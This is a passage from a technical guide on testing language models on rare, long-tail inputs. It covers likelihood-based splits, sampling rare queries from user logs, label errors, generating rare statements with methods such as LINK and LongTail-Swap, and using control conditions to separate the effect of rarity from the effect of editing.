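| Scoring model | Gap (points) | Gap with length controlled | Part due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned | 12.6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, prompted | 18.0 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | 16.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
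| GPT-2 large, prompted | 15.6 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Length explains between two-fifths and nearly three-quarters of the gap. Godbole and Jia also built a split that tested on the longest questions, regardless of likelihood. T5-base scored 50.0% on it, lower than on any of the likelihood splits. A tester who ranks Spider questions by raw log-likelihood is largely testing long questions.

The remaining gap could still come from any mismatch between training and test data, so Godbole and Jia reversed the split, training on the unlikely questions and testing on the likely ones. T5-base then scored 83.9%, better than on the random split, so dividing the data by likelihood doesn't always lower accuracy. Unlikely questions may still be harder for reasons other than rarity, and some of them did need more complex database queries.

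The choice of scoring model mattered less than it might have. The earlier comparison with T5-base showed that using GPT-2 for scoring did not unfairly penalise it in the evaluation. The medium and large versions of GPT-2 also ranked questions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.96 between their fine-tuned scores. But the evaluation sets selected using those scores differed in 16% of their examples, and T5-base did 4.2 points worse on the set selected using the large model's scores.

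### SNLI and BoolQ

Controlling for length did not shrink the gaps on the other two datasets. The table gives accuracy for the larger versions of ELECTRA and RoBERTa, with a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the scorer.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Likelihood split | Likelihood split, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ELECTRA | 91.0% | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 90.5% | 82.4% | 79.2% |
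| BoolQ, ELECTRA | 85.5% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | 84.4% | 79.3% | 78.9% |

All four gaps grew slightly, though the half-point changes on BoolQ are too small to mean much. Long SNLI sentences are apparently not much harder to judge than short ones. With length controlled, whether an example looks unlikely depends more on rare words, and Godbole and Jia think this explains some of the added difficulty on SNLI. So a tester can't assume that length inflates a gap, or correct for it with a fixed discount, and has to run the controlled version on each dataset.

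BoolQ has the smallest gaps of the three datasets. The 40% cut-off may be part of the reason, since it puts many fairly ordinary questions in the "rare" set.

### Using the method on a general model

Godbole and Jia used T5, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, all standard research models by 2022. They fine-tuned each model on the common part of a dataset and then tested it on the rare part, so their results are about generalizing from common examples to rare ones. The developer of a chat assistant, however, usually tests a finished model without fine-tuning it, and often without knowing what it was trained on.

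The ranking still works in that case, but splitting the data into training and evaluation sets no longer has a purpose. The tester can still compare the model's accuracy on examples to which GPT-2 assigns high and low probability. Lower accuracy on the low-probability examples would show that such text is harder for the model, but not whether the model had seen few similar examples.

Public datasets such as Spider, SNLI and BoolQ have also been online for years, so a current model may have trained on their evaluation questions and answers. If it memorized rare and common examples equally well, the gap in accuracy between them would disappear and the model would look robust. A tester can reduce this risk by selecting rare inputs from data collected after the model's training ended, such as a product's recent user queries.

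### Sampling from user logs

A random sample of user queries will contain many rare ones if the tail is large, but very few of any one kind. An intent that accounts for one query in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Testers therefore group the logged queries by intent and oversample the small groups.

To estimate how common each intent is, software converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups queries with similar embeddings, and the size of each cluster serves as the estimate. Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, follows roughly this procedure (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarizes what each conversation is about, and Clio clusters the summaries, which should make the groups depend more on intent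 than on phrasing. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49.

Clustering tends to lose the rarest queries. Clio's algorithm, k-means, assigns every conversation to its nearest cluster, so a lone question about nitisinone would probably end up in a large group about medicines. Clio also deletes small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on Clio, gives the example of deleting clusters with fewer than 50 chats. In a sample of a million conversations, that threshold would remove any group rarer than one in 20,000.

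Other algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, leave isolated items out of every cluster. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic*, Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran HDBSCAN on a public set of a million chats and excluded the outliers, which makes sense when looking for the main topics. The excluded group can be large. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) applied HDBSCAN to AI agents' posts and comments on a social network, and the algorithm initially left out 49.9% of the posts and 39.7% of the comments. Anyone testing on rare inputs should sample from this leftover group as well as from the small clusters.

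Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *RealClawBench* from the logs of OpenClaw, a system in which users ask an AI agent to edit files, run commands and do similar work on their computers. They started with 450,766 calls from 110,170 sessions. They kept only the sessions that used tools, then removed noise and repeated attempts, which left 40,713. They drew candidate requests from these before judging quality, so that a strict quality filter could not change the intended mix of tasks. They gave common categories places in proportion to their share of use and guaranteed rare categories a minimum number.

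The finished test has 281 tasks, and the best of 14 models solved 65.8% of them. Its mix of task types stayed close to that of the logs, but 281 tasks can represent only broad categories. A kind of request that makes up one session in a thousand has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a proportional sample of that size. Lv and colleagues also rejected requests that a program couldn't score, such as matters of taste, and requests that relied on private services they couldn't imitate, so the test excludes any rare requests of these kinds.

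Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, looked for unusual requests without clustering the queries. They took about 5,000 travel queries from four months of logs at Amap, a Chinese map service, and ranked them by repeatedly picking the query farthest from all those already picked. The first few queries in such a ranking cover many intents, but they also tend to include garbled queries, which are far from everything else too.

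Once a tester has oversampled rare groups, the average score no longer describes ordinary use. *RealCompanion* (2026) handles this by keeping two samples separate. A proportional sample of 1,169 usable messages contained only 40 that required memory of earlier conversations. A search through 11,581 other messages found 364 more, enough to compare models on such messages. The paper bases all its frequency estimates on the proportional sample alone.

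Grouping queries by intent finds rare content. To look for rare wording, a tester could rank the queries within one large cluster by likelihood. Since these queries all have roughly the same intent, the least likely ones should mostly be unusual in their wording.

Request frequencies in public logs can be misleading. WildChat, a widely used collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, contains large families of nearly identical prompts that appear to come from automated scripts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in daily traffic to these prompts and discarded all data from September 2024 onwards. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead kept at most five prompts that share the same first 100 characters. Without such filtering, one person's translation script can make an obscure request look common. But removing all repeats, including those from different users, also removes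 the information about which requests are common and which are rare.

### Junk, wrong labels and unanswerable queries

Many of the rare inputs in a log are not worth testing on. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, started with over 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930, about 5%. They removed greetings, test strings and messages that made no sense without the preceding conversation. They also needed unusually detailed queries, so the share of junk was certainly lower than 95%.

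Wrong labels can do more damage because they look like model failures. Let $\pi$ be the share of all examples with a wrong label, $f$ the share of examples that the tester selects, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled examples that end up in the selection. The share of wrong labels among the selected examples is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo (*Hard or Mislabeled?*, 2026) used this formula to study image tests made of pictures that existing models get wrong. About 11.1% of the labels in the full collection were wrong, compared with 61% among the pictures that all 66 models missed. The formula also applies to inputs selected for rarity, though one should not expect as high a share of wrong labels.

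Label errors can make a model look worse on rare inputs even if they are only mildly concentrated there. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. Suppose a test set has 3.3% wrong labels, and 30% of them fall in the rarest 10% of examples. Then 9.9% of the rare examples have wrong labels, compared with 2.6% of the others. A perfect model would score about 7 points lower on the rare examples, a gap as large as the one on Spider after controlling for length.

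Label errors are probably somewhat concentrated among rare inputs. One SNLI example in Godbole and Jia's evaluation data pairs "Martial artists perform in front of a crowd outdoors" with "There is a crown outdoors", and the label says that the first sentence implies the second. The typo "crown" makes the second sentence less likely and also makes the label wrong. Their scoring method for SNLI may add to the problem, because GPT-2 estimates the likelihood of the second sentence from a prompt that includes the label, and a wrong label tends to make the sentence look unlikely.

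On SNLI, people's agreement with the official labels fell from 88.7% on random splits to 83.6% on the likelihood split, while ELECTRA's accuracy fell by 8.4 points. People's drop was more than half as large as the model's, and may have been due to wrong labels, ambiguous sentences or harder ones. With length controlled, people lost 4.3 points and ELECTRA lost 9.4, which shows a clearer deficit in the model. Godbole and Jia read some of another model's errors and attributed only a small fraction to bad labels.

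People should check the selected examples for labeling errors. ImageNet-A, one of the image tests Guo examined, began with pictures that a model had misclassified, but human annotators then picked out the clear ones. Only about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in the original collection. Two AI models that Guo used as checkers missed most of these errors, finding mistakes in just 4.0% of the labels. Reviewers should also check a sample of the common examples, since cleaning only the rare ones would make the gap look too small.

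Some queries have correct labels but no possible answer. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (2026) reports that business chat logs contain many queries to which the right response is to ask for clarification, decline or pass the user to a person. Cheng and colleagues had three models judge whether each travel query could be solved. They made a separate test from 100 queries that all three judged unsolvable, and a model scores on it by recognizing that a query can't be solved. They left queries on which the three disagreed out of both the solvable and unsolvable sets, which avoids doubtful labels but may remove some of the strangest legitimate requests.

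Cruder filters remove even more rare inputs. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026) dropped the shortest and longest quarters of its customer queries to get rid of fragments and pasted documents. That is reasonable for a test of typical use, but in a tail test it would throw away half the data, including much of what the tester was looking for.

### The rare end of a dataset

The least likely examples in a dataset are rare only relative to that dataset. Some of the SNLI sentences that RoBERTa got wrong depended on knowing what crowdsurfing is, or that Lincoln Logs are a toy. Plenty of people know both, but these topics are in SNLI's tail because its annotators mostly wrote about more everyday things. Ranking the dataset's examples also can't find inputs that the annotators never wrote.

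Logs are also limited by who uses the product. WildChat's creators offered free access through a site for machine-learning developers, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that its users are probably more technical than average. In the million-chat set that Bhandarkar and colleagues used, many users came to compare models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in that set than in WildChat, so a trick question could be common in one log and rare in the other.

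Godbole and Jia accept that when a dataset has few or no examples of some type, writing new ones may be the only option. Even large logs can have too few. *CG-Probes* (2026) began with 79,658 search queries from a Czech cancer centre's website and graded a selection of them from 0 to 2 on several scales. To get enough queries with the top grades, it had to add some written by a language model, which made up about 65% of the top grade on one scale and 97% on another.

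## Writing new rare inputs

A tester who can't find enough of some rare kind of input has to write new ones. Simply asking a language model for unusual examples tends to produce ones no rarer than the model's usual output.

One cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text and so becomes good at producing likely text. Developers then tune the model towards responses that people rate highly, which seems to narrow its output further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still tended to find a response more helpful if an untuned model considered it more likely. When several answers are equally good, tuning towards such ratings should raise each answer's original probability to a power $\gamma$ greater than one:

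$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{original}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, a common answer has a probability of 90%, and a rare one has 10%. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.01, so the rare answer's share falls to about 1.2%.

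Telling a model to avoid its most common answer may only make it repeat a different one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 42 in 78% of its replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. GPT-4o could describe a spread of answers accurately when they asked for the whole spread in one reply, so its difficulty was in producing varied answers one at a time.

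People have a related problem. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) cites work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone trying to write unusual questions will therefore think of familiar cases first, and may not notice that those cases are familiar.

### How LINK builds a statement

*In Search of the Long-Tail* introduced a method called LINK, which builds a rare statement one part at a time. It begins with a rule that a person has written, such as this one about food allergies:

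$$\text{allergic}(X, A) \wedge \text{type of}(Z, A) \wedge \text{ingredient in}(Z, B) \rightarrow \text{cannot eat}(X, B)$$

In words, if person $X$ is allergic to $A$, ingredient $Z$ is a type of $A$, and dish $B$ contains $Z$, then $X$ can't eat $B$. Because the rule is meant to hold for any values that make its premises true, LINK has to check only the individual facts. It searches for an allergen, then an ingredient, then a dish. Suppose it has already chosen dairy and butter. It finds dishes in three steps:

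1. A language model proposes dishes that contain butter, 50 at a time and up to 200 in all. The researchers used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.
2. A second model, known as the critic, estimates the probability that each proposal is correct. For saag chicken, it judges whether this is a dish and whether butter is an ingredient in it. LINK accepts proposals above a threshold, which starts at 0.85 and falls in steps of 0.05 until something passes.
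3. A third model calculates the log-likelihood of the facts chosen so far, written as ordinary sentences. LINK keeps the least likely 75% of the options, or the least likely 200 if there are more than 200.

In the finished statement, a person who is allergic to dairy can't eat saag chicken. The butter in the dish isn't mentioned, so a model under test has to supply that fact. To produce common statements for comparison, LINK runs the same search but keeps the most likely options. Both sets use the same sentence pattern, so LINK mainly generates rare content.

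### Whether LINK's statements were rare and true

The researchers compared LINK with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 200 rules. They asked each chat model to fill in a whole rule at once, first with no mention of rarity and then with an added instruction to "use less frequent terms". For each rule, they calculated the gap in mean log-likelihood under text-davinci-003:

$$\delta = \text{mean log-likelihood of common set} - \text{mean log-likelihood of rare set}$$

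A positive gap means the supposedly rare statements were less likely. Crowdworkers also judged whether the rare statements used values of the right type, such as a real dish for $B$, and whether they were factually correct.

| | LINK | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood gap | 0.48 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Right type of value | 94.2% | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| Factually correct | 88.7% | 67.5% | 84.8% |
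| Correct on both | 84.0% | 56.4% | 78.2% |

Telling GPT-4 to use less frequent terms had almost no effect, and ChatGPT's "less frequent" statements were slightly more likely than its ordinary ones. The researchers tried ten versions of the instruction on GPT-4, including one to use terms with a lower probability under a language model, but none worked consistently better.

LINK's gap of 0.48 in natural logarithms was modest. It means a typical rare statement was about 1.6 times less likely than a typical common one if the scores are totals, or about 1.6 times less likely per token if they are averages. By comparison, replacing "food" with "sherbet" in the earlier four-token example lowered the total by 7.4, or about 1.8 per token.

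Ranking GPT-4's finished statements by likelihood barely separated the common set from the rare one. The researchers conclude that a method has to steer towards rarity during the search, but their filter was weak because it kept the least likely three-quarters of the statements. If the log-likelihoods followed a bell curve, discarding the top quarter would lower the mean by only 0.42 standard deviations, whereas keeping only the bottom tenth would lower it by 1.75. LINK can apparently be much more selective because it combines options. If 100 ingredients each lead to 200 dishes, LINK keeps the 200 least likely of 20,000 combinations, or 1%. Filtering finished statements this strictly might also work, but only if the model has written enough different ones.

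The ranking also tends to select errors. On a few sampled rules, 91% of LINK's rare statements were correct with the critic and 33% without it. With neither the critic nor the ranking, 58% were correct. False statements, such as "Butter is an ingredient in sorbet", are often unlikely, so selecting for low likelihood picks them as well as obscure true statements. Even with the critic, about one in six rare statements in the larger human evaluation had the wrong type of value or a factual error.

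### Results on the LINT dataset

The researchers used 417 rules to produce LINT, a dataset of about 108,000 statements split almost evenly between common and rare. They tested three models on 3,781 statements that people had checked. They turned each statement into 13 differently phrased questions and gave a model credit only if it answered all 13 correctly.

GPT-4's score fell from 23.6% on common statements to 18.7% on rare ones, a relative drop of 21%. ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored below 3% on both sets, so their larger relative drops mean little. People scored 83.1% on common statements and 82.4% on rare ones. But they could use search engines and answered only one version of each question, so their steady scores mostly show that the rare facts could be looked up.

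The all-or-nothing scoring makes GPT-4's drop look larger. If a model answered each version correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right for 25% of statements. At 88% per version, it would get all 13 right for 19%, so a two-point drop in ordinary accuracy would cut the all-or-nothing score by about a quarter. GPT-4's average accuracy over the 13 versions fell by between 1.6 and 4.2 points, depending on the subject area.

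Some of the expected answers are also debatable. One item states that a person is 17 years and 8 months old and concludes that the person can't drink bourbon. GPT-4 replied that this doesn't follow without knowing the country, and the answer counted as wrong.

All three models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about generation is also old, but Jang and colleagues showed with random numbers that newer models still have the tendency behind it.

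### Better ways of asking

More elaborate prompts produce more varied output. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses at a time, each with its estimated probability. This increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. In one version, they asked only for responses with a probability below 0.10, and lowering this threshold increased diversity further.

But a diverse set of answers may contain nothing rare. If a model answered "Name a US state" with all fifty states, the set would be very diverse, but every answer would be familiar. The probability instruction may also be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it worked no better than asking a model to list all the answers it could. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers after a plain request and 87.2% after a version of the probability request.

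Putting something unusual in the prompt may work better than asking for something unusual in the reply. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and topics, but approached the diversity of human poems when the prompt was especially unusual. This suggests a tester should choose the rare element first and have the model write around it.

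Asking a model directly can be enough to get rare single words. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro produce 429 rare English words, such as "gasconade" and "recondite", after lists taken from existing word databases proved too noisy. They then looked up every word's frequency and found a median Zipf value of 2.34, or about one occurrence per five million words, and a maximum of 3.81. A comparison set of 100 common words had a median of 4.97. The request probably worked because vocabulary lists are common on the web, which makes "recondite" a likely answer to a request for rare words.

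Six of the 429 words had a frequency of zero, which could mean that they were very rare or that Gemini had invented them. Singh and colleagues found all six in two dictionaries. They used the set to study heavily compressed models small enough to run on home computers. In all eight of the smallest models, compression damaged definitions of rare words more than definitions of common ones, though the difference was statistically significant in only six of them. One model misused "dirge", which means a funeral song, by writing of taking "a dirge through Europe".

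### LongTail-Swap

LINK uses a language model both to suggest rare things and to judge how likely they are. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) instead took rare words from the training data of the models they tested. They used the two corpora of BabyLM, a research competition for models trained on only 10 million or 100 million words. They counted every noun and verb and grouped the words by frequency, from one occurrence to more than 512. To avoid treating an uncommon form of a common word as rare, they left out words whose other forms would have put them in a higher-frequency group.

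The researchers then used a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, to write a sentence for each word. They swapped the rare words between two sentences to make a set of four. In their simplified example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model passes a comparison if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence than to the incorrect one. A model that always assigned the "cat" sentence the higher probability would get one comparison right and one wrong, which is chance performance.

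LongTail-Swap has three tasks:

- WordSwap tests meaning, as in the cat and boat example.
- InflectionSwap exchanges forms of one word, which produces errors such as "He couldn't sleeping last night".
- AgreementSwap tests grammatical agreement, for example by exchanging "strategist" and "strategists" before "analyzes".

A word that occurs once in a corpus may appear in a sentence that gives no hint of its meaning. To exclude such cases from WordSwap, the researchers showed Llama a sentence from the corpus with the word replaced by the invented word "blick", then asked which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept a set only if Llama passed four versions of this check, so a strong model could solve the remaining items from a single example of each word.

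Algayres and colleagues tested eight model designs, each trained once on each corpus. After training on the smaller corpus, average accuracy on WordSwap was 32 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones. With the larger corpus, the gap was 29 points. On AgreementSwap, the gaps were 13 and 8 points. AgreementSwap scores had no clear relationship with word frequency for the larger corpus, perhaps because a model can recognize a plural from its ending without having learned the word.

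The designs also differed more on rare words. On WordSwap with the larger corpus, the gap between the best and worst designs was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common. At that ratio, two models 3 points apart on common words would be about 11 points apart on rare ones. A developer who compared models only on common words could easily overlook the larger gap on rare ones.

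How well models learned a word depended on more than how often it occurred in training. Models trained on 100 million words did better on the rarest words than models trained on 10 million, even when those words occurred equally often in each corpus. Algayres and colleagues think the models learned more about the surrounding words from the larger corpus. How a model divided text into tokens also mattered. Splitting text into single letters helped with grammar but generally hurt performance on meaning. A model that treated each word as one token scored at chance on the meanings of words that occurred once in the larger corpus.

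The method requires access to the full training text, which rules out most commercial models. The models in the study were tiny by current standards, and much of their training text was transcribed speech, which has a shorter tail than written text. The inflection and agreement tasks work only in English. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is also very different from answering a user's question, so the results are better evidence about how small models learn words than about how an assistant handles unusual requests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses similar sentence pairs, built from templates, to control word frequency in grammar tests.

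Automatic processing is also less reliable on rare inputs. The ten sample verbs from LongTail-Swap's rarest group include "lengthwise", "heliolatry" and "clayey", which are not verbs, while all ten from the most common group are verbs. The later checks may have removed some of these mistakes, but a tester who relied on the software's labels would start with more errors in the rare set.

### Other methods that check for rarity

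Some generation methods from 2026 also use corpus counts to choose the starting material or filter the results. *LUMOS* (2026) fixed the rarity of its subjects in advance by selecting names that occurred exactly once in a training corpus, then had a model write multiple-choice questions about them.

To test how models respond to things that don't exist, *PhantomBench* (2026) had a model invent terms and names, searched for each one in a web-scale corpus and discarded any that appeared, leaving 62,411. Raters found the invented terms as plausible as rare real ones, so a made-up item could easily slip into a test of rare facts. Finding no matches for an item in a corpus is not enough to show that it is real but rare.

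*TailNLG* defined rarity by Wikidata statements and also checked perplexity. Qwen and Llama models generally had higher perplexity on text about its rare entities, as expected, but Gemma models had lower perplexity on it. A check with Gemma alone would have suggested that the rare entities were the more predictable ones.

### Generating, scoring and verifying rare inputs

To write new rare inputs, a tester can start with a rule or question template and fill in one part at a time, preferably from a corpus or reference list with known frequencies. If a model suggests the parts instead, as in LINK, the test can't include anything that model never learned. LINK also avoided relationships that models were unlikely to have learned, such as the heights of particular trees, and its critic model sometimes rejected correct facts that it had low confidence in. These choices made the statements more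 accurate but probably excluded some of the rarest facts.

The tester should then score each finished input for rarity, since an input can be much more or less unusual than its parts, and discard any that score below a threshold set in advance. A model that helped select the parts shouldn't be the only one to score the result. The threshold could be based on real use. For example, the tester could keep only inputs less likely than 90% of a product's logged queries of similar length.

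Selecting for rarity also concentrates errors, so the answers need checking after this selection. Another model can remove obvious mistakes, but it may share the generator's gaps in knowledge, so people with reliable sources should do the final check. Both stages discard inputs, so the initial set must be much larger than the test. If one candidate in five is rare enough and 84% of those have correct answers, a test of 500 inputs requires about 3,000 candidates.

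If a model writes the final question around the rare parts, it will probably use ordinary phrasing, so the question will test rare content but not rare wording. To test rare wording, the tester has to choose the phrasing deliberately and compare results with those on a plain version of the same question.

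## Separating rarity from everything else that changed

A model that scores lower on rare inputs than on common ones may be failing for a reason other than rarity. Rare inputs are often harder, and they can be ambiguous, sound unnatural or have a wrong label. Tokenizers also tend to split rare words into more pieces. Comparing each rare input with a plain version doesn't rule out these causes, because rewriting a question can change several of them at once.

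### Three conditions

A tester can remove much of this uncertainty by scoring the model on three versions of each item:

1. The original.
2. A control condition, which has the same kind of edit but uses common material.
3. The test condition, which has the same kind of edit but uses rare material.

The drop from the first score to the second is the cost of editing, and the further drop from the second to the third is the cost of rarity. If $A$ stands for accuracy,

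$$A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{rare}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{common}})}_{\text{cost of editing}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{common}} - A_{\text{rare}})}_{\text{cost of rarity}}$$

For the question "Should I take ibuprofen with food?", the control could replace ibuprofen with amoxicillin, another common drug, and the test condition could replace it with nitisinone, a rarely prescribed one. If the model had memorized the ibuprofen question from a public test set, both swaps would remove that advantage, so the resulting drop in accuracy would be attributed to editing the question, not to the drug's rarity.

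The subtraction removes only the side effects that the two edits share. If the nitisinone question is harder than the amoxicillin question for reasons other than rarity, the extra difficulty is still counted as an effect of rarity, so the tester has to check for such differences separately.

### The cost of swapping words in FreqBLiMP

White and Arase compared these conditions on a test of grammar in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (March 2026, not peer reviewed). They started with BLiMP, a public set of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". As in LongTail-Swap, a model passes by assigning the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

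The FreqBLiMP software replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with words from a chosen band of the Zipf word-frequency scale. The common band ran from 3.6 to 5.0, the rare band from 2.2 to 3.0, and the very rare band from 1.2 to 2.0, which is at most one occurrence per ten million words. A rare version of one sentence pair was "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". The software did not change names, gave each new word the right ending, and replaced verbs only with verbs that fit the same sentence structure.

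The table gives accuracy in percent and the two drops in accuracy in percentage points. The drop due to rarity is the difference in accuracy between common and very rare words.

| Model | Original | Common | Rare | Very rare | Cost of editing | Cost of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.6 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
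| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 8.9 points in total, of which 7.2 came from substitution and 1.7 from rarity. A tester who compared only the originals with the very rare versions would have overstated the effect of rarity about fivefold. White and Arase think substitution lowered accuracy partly because it made sentences less plausible and put together words that don't normally go together.

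In *FreqBLiMP*, the same researchers rebuilt the dataset by generating new sentences from BLiMP's templates instead of swapping words in finished ones. They also checked more closely which words fit where. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6% on the original sentences, 75.7% with common words and 73.9% with very rare ones. The drop due to editing shrank by almost half, to 3.9 points, while the drop due to rarity stayed just under 2 points. This is some evidence that the subtraction separates the two effects, since a gentler edit should reduce the first drop without changing the second.

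The second version also covered larger models. Across seven base models (models without chat training) of up to 72 billion parameters, the effect of editing ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 4.2 points, while rarity lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.6 points. For Gemma-4-31B, the whole drop came from rarity and none from editing. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of editing on one model and subtract it from another model's results.

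### Very unlikely sentences that models still judge correctly

The models assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. In *FreqBLiMP*, the log-likelihood per word fell by an average of 2.58 from the most common words to the least common. Assuming natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less likely, which would make an eight-word sentence nearly a billion times less likely.

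The models' preference for the grammatical sentence hardly changed. White and Arase measured it as the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{grammatical}) - \log p(\text{ungrammatical})$$

With common words, the average margin was 2.70, so the grammatical sentence was typically about 15 times as likely as the ungrammatical one. With very rare words, the average margin was 2.62, or about 14 times as likely. The margin barely changes because the two sentences share most of their rare words, whose low probabilities largely cancel out.

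A model can therefore handle a very unlikely input well. A chat assistant only has to respond to a user's question, not predict it. Low likelihood is useful for finding inputs to test, but it is not evidence that the model will fail on them.

### Where rare words did cause errors

Accuracy fell only slightly on average, but the change differed greatly between grammatical patterns. In March, accuracy fell most from common to very rare words on agreement such as "that man" (3.6 points) and on argument structure, which includes whether a verb can take an object (3.5 points). It rose by 2.8 points on a group of patterns that includes "He is tough to work with" against "He is likely to work with".

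Only some of these results held up in the rebuilt dataset. Scores on argument structure fell again, by 4.1 points, but scores on agreement such as "that man" rose by 0.7. Scores on the "tough" group fell by 3.3 points, although White and Arase interpret that result cautiously because too few rare words fit some of its constructions. A difference of a few points on one pattern can easily depend on how the researchers built the sentences.

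Accuracy fell most clearly when the right answer depended on knowing a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" normally can't. On one set of passive sentences like these, average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8%.

Scores on subject-verb agreement improved by 2.5 points, probably because word endings show which verb is correct and common words can be misleading. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb. Replacing "sergeants" with "zombis" weakens this effect.

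Users' questions often depend on knowing the rare word, as the nitisinone question does. The average drop of about 2 points is therefore weak evidence of how much rare content would lower an assistant's accuracy.

The measured effect of rarity also depends on the scoring method. Rare words lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 4.5 points when White and Arase asked it directly whether each sentence was acceptable, but by 1.4 points when they used sentence probabilities. The difference was larger in the test of whether a verb can go without an object ("Shysters thieve" against "Shysters chasten"). Accuracy by direct question fell from 87.0% to 72.6%, while accuracy by probability was already low with common words, at 66.6%, and fell only to 65.0%.

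Sentence probability is an especially poor guide to chat models. The chat version of Gemma-4-31B scored 58.9% when judged by probability and 88.3% when asked directly. The March results cover only four base models of at most 8 billion parameters, all scored by probability. The later results cover more models and scoring methods, but are still limited to English sentences built from templates. Both sets of results take word frequencies from wordfreq, not from the models' training data.

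### Checking meaning, answers and naturalness

Human reviewers should check that each of an item's three versions has one clear, correct answer. If an edit is supposed to preserve the meaning, reviewers can answer the original and edited questions without seeing the official answer, and the tester can discard items whose answers differ.

For *FreqBLiMP*, three native speakers judged 720 sentence pairs from 12 patterns and could say they were unable to decide. On the eight patterns chosen because the models' accuracy had declined, they were undecided 15.6% of the time with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. On three patterns where the models had been stable, their accuracy stayed at about 98%.

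White and Arase then kept only the pairs on which at least two annotators chose the intended answer. This reduced the models' decline on the eight patterns from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear items may have caused more than a third of the original decline.

The filter may also have removed valid rare items. On the very rare pairs, 53.8% of the undecided replies in these patterns came from annotators who didn't know the words. "Every opa isn't slicing himself" is grammatical, since an opa is a grandfather, but the annotators didn't know the word. Reviewers should have a dictionary when they check whether an item has one correct answer, so that the tester doesn't discard items simply for being rare.

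Unnaturalness is harder to control for. Annotators rated naturalness from 1 to 5, and on the eight declining patterns the average fell from 3.28 with common words to 2.27 with very rare ones. But the stable patterns scored only 2.15 and 2.00, and the models did no worse on their very rare sentences than on their common ones, so unnaturalness alone doesn't explain the models' decline on the other eight.

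White and Arase also counted how often pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, occurred together in a large corpus. They compared sentences with the same grammatical pattern and frequency band. The quarter with the most familiar combinations scored 78.0%, and the quarter with the least familiar scored 75.8%. This 2.2-point difference is much smaller than the losses on the worst patterns but larger than the average loss from rarity, so testers should check how natural the word combinations are before reporting an average loss that small.

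### Token length

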